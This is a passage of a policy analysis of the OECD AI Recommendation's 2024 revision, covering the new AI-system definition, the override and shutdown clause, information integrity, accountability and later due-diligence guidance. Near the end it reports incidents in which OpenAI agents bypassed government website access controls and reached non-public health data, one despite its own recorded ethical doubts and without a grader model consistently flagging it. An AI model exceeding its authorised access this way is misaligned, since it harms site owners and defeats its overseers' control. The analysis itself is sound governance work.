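The ministers also told the OECD what to concentrate on in international discussions of AI. They described disinformation, misinformation and algorithmic bias as "a major risk to our societies, democratic values and trust in institutions". They did not mention cybersecurity, which had shared first place in the questionnaire, or loss of control in the paragraph, though they did mention the coming summits in Seoul and Paris. They asked the OECD to draw up a plan covering the gains and dangers that AI brings to working life.

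The unions had wanted more from the meeting. TUAC (2024) had sent ministers a submission with a chapter headed "Humans in control of artificial intelligence", and its general secretary, Veronica Nilsson, took part in the meeting. Afterwards, in *OECD Ministerial Council overlooks collective bargaining and social dialogue*, TUAC welcomed the emphasis on inclusive growth but objected to the omission named in the title. Neither term appears in the statement, although the AI Recommendation does mention social dialogue as one way to secure a fair transition for workers.

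### Later work and the number of Adherents

In July 2024 the OECD and GPAI merged their work on AI. According to the OECD, the partnership now has 46 members, including India, Senegal and Serbia, which are not among the known Adherents. The OECD also runs the Hiroshima process reporting framework, now in its second version, under which AI developers describe how they manage risks. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* is the first in a series of blog posts on the companies' reports. The second, *Governing agentic AI*, covers how companies govern AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

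The Recommendation had 47 Adherents in May 2024: the 38 OECD members, eight other countries and the EU. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) describes it as one of ten non-member states to join. That would make the total 48 if the ten include the EU, or 49 if they do not. The OECD's overview page still gave 47 in August 2026, probably because the OECD had not updated it.

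## What the revision changed in the text, and why

The Council rewrote the definition of an AI system in November 2023. In May 2024, ministers changed the wording of all ten principles, in one case by a single word, but left the preamble's list of concerns unchanged. Generative AI was the main reason for the revision, although the revised text does not use the term.

### The new definition of an AI system

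The digital committee and its working party approved the new definition on 16 October 2023, while still preparing the five-year report, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The OECD refers to a "window of opportunity" without explaining it. The EU was then in the last months of negotiating the AI Act.

An AI system is now a machine-based system that has "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that influence "physical or virtual environments". The OECD (2023) gave five aims for the change:

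- Objectives can be implicit. In 2019 they had to be "human-defined", but a system that learns from examples can pursue an aim that nobody wrote down.
- The definition mentions input, which people or machines may supply.
- "Content" joins the list of outputs, so the Recommendation clearly covers systems that write text or make pictures.
- "Physical" replaces "real", for clarity and to match other international texts.
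- Systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment", because some go on changing once people are using them.

The AI Act's definition follows the OECD's almost word for word. The Council of Europe's treaty also borrowed the OECD's new description of the AI lifecycle, which was still a proposal at the time.

### The changes of May 2024

The committee judged the 2019 text "fit for purpose overall" and presented its proposals as updates. The table compares the 2019 wording with the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The reasons for the changes come from the five-year report.

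| Part of the text | 2019 | May 2024 | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system lifecycle | Four phases, the first with several steps inside it | One list of seven phases, including adapting existing models and retirement | Clearer, with the same substance |
| AI knowledge | Skills and resources for taking part in the lifecycle | Adds "including managing risks" | Risk management belongs among those skills |
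| 1.1 Growth and well-being | Protection of "natural environments" | Adds "environmental sustainability" | Its importance has grown considerably |
| 1.2 Human rights and values | "Human-centred values and fairness" as the title; "human determination" | Rule of law, human rights, democratic values and privacy in the title; "human agency and oversight"; false information; misuse | The title should match the text; generative AI raised new concerns |
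| 1.3 Transparency | Plain reasons for people whom a system harms | Plain explanations for everyone affected, "where feasible and useful"; systems' "capabilities and limitations" | Clearer guidance on what information to give |
| 1.4 Safety | No "unreasonable safety risk"; traceability; risk management | Security risks; override and shutdown; information integrity | Debate on loss of control; convincing synthetic content |
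| 1.5 Accountability | One sentence on answering for AI systems | Adds traceability, risk management, responsible business conduct, labour rights and intellectual property | Traceability and risk management apply to all five values |
| 2.1 Research | Open datasets; "inappropriate bias" | Adds open science and open-source tools; "harmful bias" | Open science and open-source tools have been critical to AI's development |
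| 2.2 Digital ecosystem | "Digital technologies and infrastructure" | Data, computing power and connectivity; an "inclusive, dynamic, sustainable, and interoperable" ecosystem | Access for varied users; growing need for computing power |
| 2.3 Policy environment | Controlled testing; review of existing rules | Adds "outcome-based approaches" and co-operation between jurisdictions | The old title was too broad; national rules should be compatible |
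| 2.4 Jobs and skills | Support for displaced workers; job quality | Adds social protection and the quality of public services | Ways to support displaced workers and improve services |
| 2.5 International co-operation | "Metrics" | "Indicators" | A clearer term |
| Reports to the Council | Within five years of adoption, then "regularly" | Within five years of the revision, then at least every ten years | None |

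The changes to the government policies are mostly small. The outcome-based approaches in 2.3 are rules that set a result and let companies choose how to reach it. The word "sustainable" in 2.2 is the text's closest reference to AI's energy use. The OECD's five-year report explains that the word includes minimising the ecosystem's carbon footprint and use of resources, but the Recommendation itself does not include this explanation.

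The next report to the Council is due by May 2029. After that, the committee can report at any time but doesn't have to until 2039. That is a very long interval for a technology that made part of the 2019 text outdated in four years.

### Overriding and shutting down a system

Paragraph 1.4(b) is new. It calls for mechanisms to override, repair or retire an AI system "safely as needed" when the system threatens to cause "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". In the five-year report, the OECD traced the clause to the debate about humans losing control over AI systems.

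The clause is much broader than that origin. It applies to a system that only risks causing harm, and to one that misbehaves without harming anyone. It would cover a recruitment program that begins to reject older applicants, as well as an AI agent that resists its operators.

But the clause does not specify who must provide the mechanisms. All AI actors should apply the principles according to their roles, so a developer and the company using its system could each expect the other to provide them. In its background note to the current text, the OECD describes stopping systems "by human interaction", but those words are not in the clause, so an automatic cut-off would also satisfy it.

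The clause also does not call for checking that the mechanism works. This is a serious gap if the concern is loss of control, because people worry about systems capable enough to evade or disable their controls.

### False information and free expression

Ministers addressed false information in two places. Under Principle 1.2, respect for democratic and human-centred values now includes "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI". Misinformation is false content that people spread without meaning to deceive, while disinformation is intended to deceive. Paragraph 1.4(c) calls for mechanisms to "bolster information integrity", which means protecting people's ability to get accurate, evidence-based and varied information.

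The committee's reason was that synthetic content was becoming more realistic and convincing. It feared that such content could distort public debate and markets, incite violence, and damage democratic processes. The word "amplified" fits an algorithm that spreads a false post better than a model that writes one, but the committee evidently meant both, because it wrote of the "creation and propagation" of such content.

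Both paragraphs protect freedom of expression. The committee argued that information integrity supports that freedom, which includes the freedom to seek and receive information. But the two aims can conflict. An official who decides what counts as disinformation can use the label against critics, and a company under pressure to remove falsehoods may remove lawful opinions too. The text leaves governments and companies to balance the two aims, but 1.2 refers them to rights under "applicable international law", which is a better safeguard than national law alone.

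### Misuse and unintended uses

The 2019 safety principle already covered "foreseeable use or misuse", and that phrase remains. The revised Principle 1.2 adds safeguards against risks from "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse". This wording omits "foreseeable", so a developer can't as easily excuse itself by saying it never expected a particular use.

The OECD explained that people can repurpose adaptable systems for tasks their designers did not intend, and that malicious users can use them for cyber-attacks or disinformation. Unintentional misuse can result from human error, technical failure or unforeseen circumstances. The term "intended purpose" is clear for a program that scores loan applications, but it means very little for a chatbot that its developer sells for almost any task.

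### From safety to accountability

Traceability and risk management were part of the safety principle in 2019. The committee concluded that both apply to all the values and every phase of the lifecycle, so ministers moved them to accountability. A company should therefore keep records that would help someone investigate discrimination or a breach of privacy as well as an accident. The move matters less for risk management, because the 2019 list of risks already included privacy and bias.

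Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, tried to measure the revision's effect by repeating their earlier sorting of 74 types of requirement in national AI rules under the five values. Accountability's share rose to 32%, with the largest increases in Canada and the United States, while safety's share fell. No country's rules had changed, so the figures measure how much regulation concerns risk management, not whether the revision made anyone more accountable.

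Ministers also rewrote the list of risks. They changed "bias" to "harmful bias", which the committee explained as bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination or reinforces stereotypes. They also added labour rights and intellectual property rights. The committee said concern about intellectual property had "increased dramatically" with generative AI, and pointed to unlicensed material in training data and disputes over who owns what AI produces. The revised text lists the risk to intellectual property rights but does not say whether a developer needs permission to train on copyrighted work.

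The same paragraph calls for "responsible business conduct", including co-operation with suppliers and users. The committee had in mind hardware makers, investors, rights holders and research institutions, among others. This brings in companies that supply or finance AI developers but don't build AI systems.

### Qualifiers and the duty to explain

Several of the new duties come with qualifiers. Override mechanisms and co-operation with suppliers should be in place "as appropriate". Mechanisms for information integrity apply only "where technically feasible", and plain explanations only "where feasible and useful".

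In its April report, the committee described the proposed clauses on overriding systems and on information integrity without the phrases "as appropriate" or "where technically feasible", and it gave no reason for adding them. The report summarises the proposals, so the draft itself may already have contained the phrases, and their absence from the report does not prove that anyone weakened the text at the last moment.

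Some of this caution is reasonable. No technique reliably identifies all AI-generated text, so an unconditional duty would have been impossible to meet. "As appropriate" is harder to defend in the override clause, because the word "safely" already covers cases where an operator can't simply switch a system off, such as when it is steering an aircraft.

The revision broadened the duty to explain decisions but weakened it for people harmed by a system. Under the 2019 text, these people should be able to challenge the outcome using "plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors, and the logic" behind it. The 2024 text extends plain information to everyone affected and adds the sources of the data, but only where this is feasible and useful, and it does not specify who judges that. People harmed by a system should still receive information that enables them to challenge the output,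 but that information no longer has to be plain or cover the system's logic.

A bank that refuses a loan could therefore argue that it can't explain its model in plain terms, and give the applicant only the data it used. That argument would have been harder to make under the 2019 wording, although that wording also required only information "appropriate to the context". Giardini and Fritz describe the opposite change, in which the new version links plain information to challenging a decision, but the two texts don't support this.

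### What the text leaves out

The revised text sets no capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (at cyber-attacks, for instance) above which a developer must take extra precautions. It does not require tests before release, outside audits or incident reports, and it bans no use of AI. The new definition of the lifecycle includes a phase to "test, evaluate, verify and validate", but it does not require anyone to carry out that phase. Like any OECD Recommendation, the revised text is not enforceable.

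Governments knew of stricter rules, such as the EU's AI Act, which the five-year report describes. The Act requires high-risk systems to pass an assessment before sale and bans some uses.

The committee's defence was that a standard for such a fast-moving field should be "sufficiently flexible to stand the test of time". This is partly convincing, since any threshold ministers set in May 2024 would probably be out of date by now. But the pace of the technology does not explain why they did not ask developers to set and publish their own thresholds, which would not have required ministers to fix a number.

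### Both texts applied to an AI agent that exceeded its instructions

In October 2026 OpenAI added four cases to its public list of misbehaving AI agents, bringing the total to 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one from June. An internal OpenAI model was doing a research task when a government website refused its request. The model bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning repeatedly included doubts about whether this was ethical, but it carried on. A second model, which graded the work, did not consistently flag the behaviour. OpenAI discovered and disclosed the case only months later.

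Both versions of the Recommendation cover the whole lifecycle of an AI system, so they apply even to a model that a company uses only internally. Under the 2019 text, the clearest failing is in managing digital security risks. The safety standard fits less well, because OpenAI could argue that copying hospital statistics endangered nobody. The 2024 wording weakens that argument by adding security risks to the standard. Paragraph 1.4(b) fits better still because it covers undesired behaviour, and getting round the controls was undesired whether or not it did any harm.

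The new wording on misuse does not cover this case, because the three kinds of use listed in 1.2 all concern what people do with AI. Nobody misused the model, which was carrying out its assigned task by means its developer had not authorised.

An override mechanism would not have helped much either. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the model at any time, but nobody knew there was a reason to. Paragraph 1.4(b) does not mention detection. Ongoing risk management arguably includes watching what a model does, but how closely a company should watch depends on the context, and the company could present an automated grader as its safeguard.

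Traceability worked better, because OpenAI could reconstruct what had happened from the model's recorded reasoning. But neither text specifies which records a developer must keep or who may see them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should include and what information developers should keep for investigators.

Both versions call on AI actors to make stakeholders aware of their interactions with AI systems. This arguably covers a website's owner, but the provision sets no deadline and does not mention incidents. A similar case in Australia, an OECD member, shows why these gaps matter. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into both public and non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI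 agent hacks government health portal* (2026). It accessed the files on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI notified the responsible agency 12 weeks later, on 10 September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) adds that the company found no evidence that the agent had reached individual records.

OpenAI has acknowledged the gap, writing in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment" (behaviour that developers did not authorise or want).

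Forlini reports that after these incidents OpenAI blocked its models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. These steps are in the spirit of the revised text, but it would not have required the company to take them beforehand.

### What the OECD and governments have built on it

The new definition has had the most direct legal effect, because the part of the EU's AI Act that contains it has applied since February 2025.

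The OECD's main addition is guidance for companies, the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), which two of its committees approved on 26 January 2026. Due diligence means that a company looks for the harm its business might cause and acts to prevent it. The guidance came out on 19 February, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, and it puts into practice both the AI Recommendation and the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. It therefore partly explains the phrase "responsible business conduct", which ministers added in 2024 without explaining it.

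In a blog post, the OECD calls its due diligence guidance for responsible AI "internationally agreed" and "government-backed", and says it is for companies that invest in, develop or use AI. Governments have helped to promote it. AusNCP, the Australian office that handles complaints under the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, describes it in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) as the most comprehensive guidance available on managing AI risks. The office also reports that the OECD released the guidance at the India AI Impact Summit and planned an online tool for mid-2026 that would let companies compare the guidance with national frameworks.

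In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch calls the guidance a useful resource but regrets that it "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, had spent two years pressing for stronger wording. Its complaint matters because some Adherents had found the Principles too general to act on, and guidance for companies was an obvious place to be more specific.

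The OECD has also published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which describe what AI systems can do. The indicators set no limits, but governments could use such measures to set the thresholds that the Recommendation lacks.
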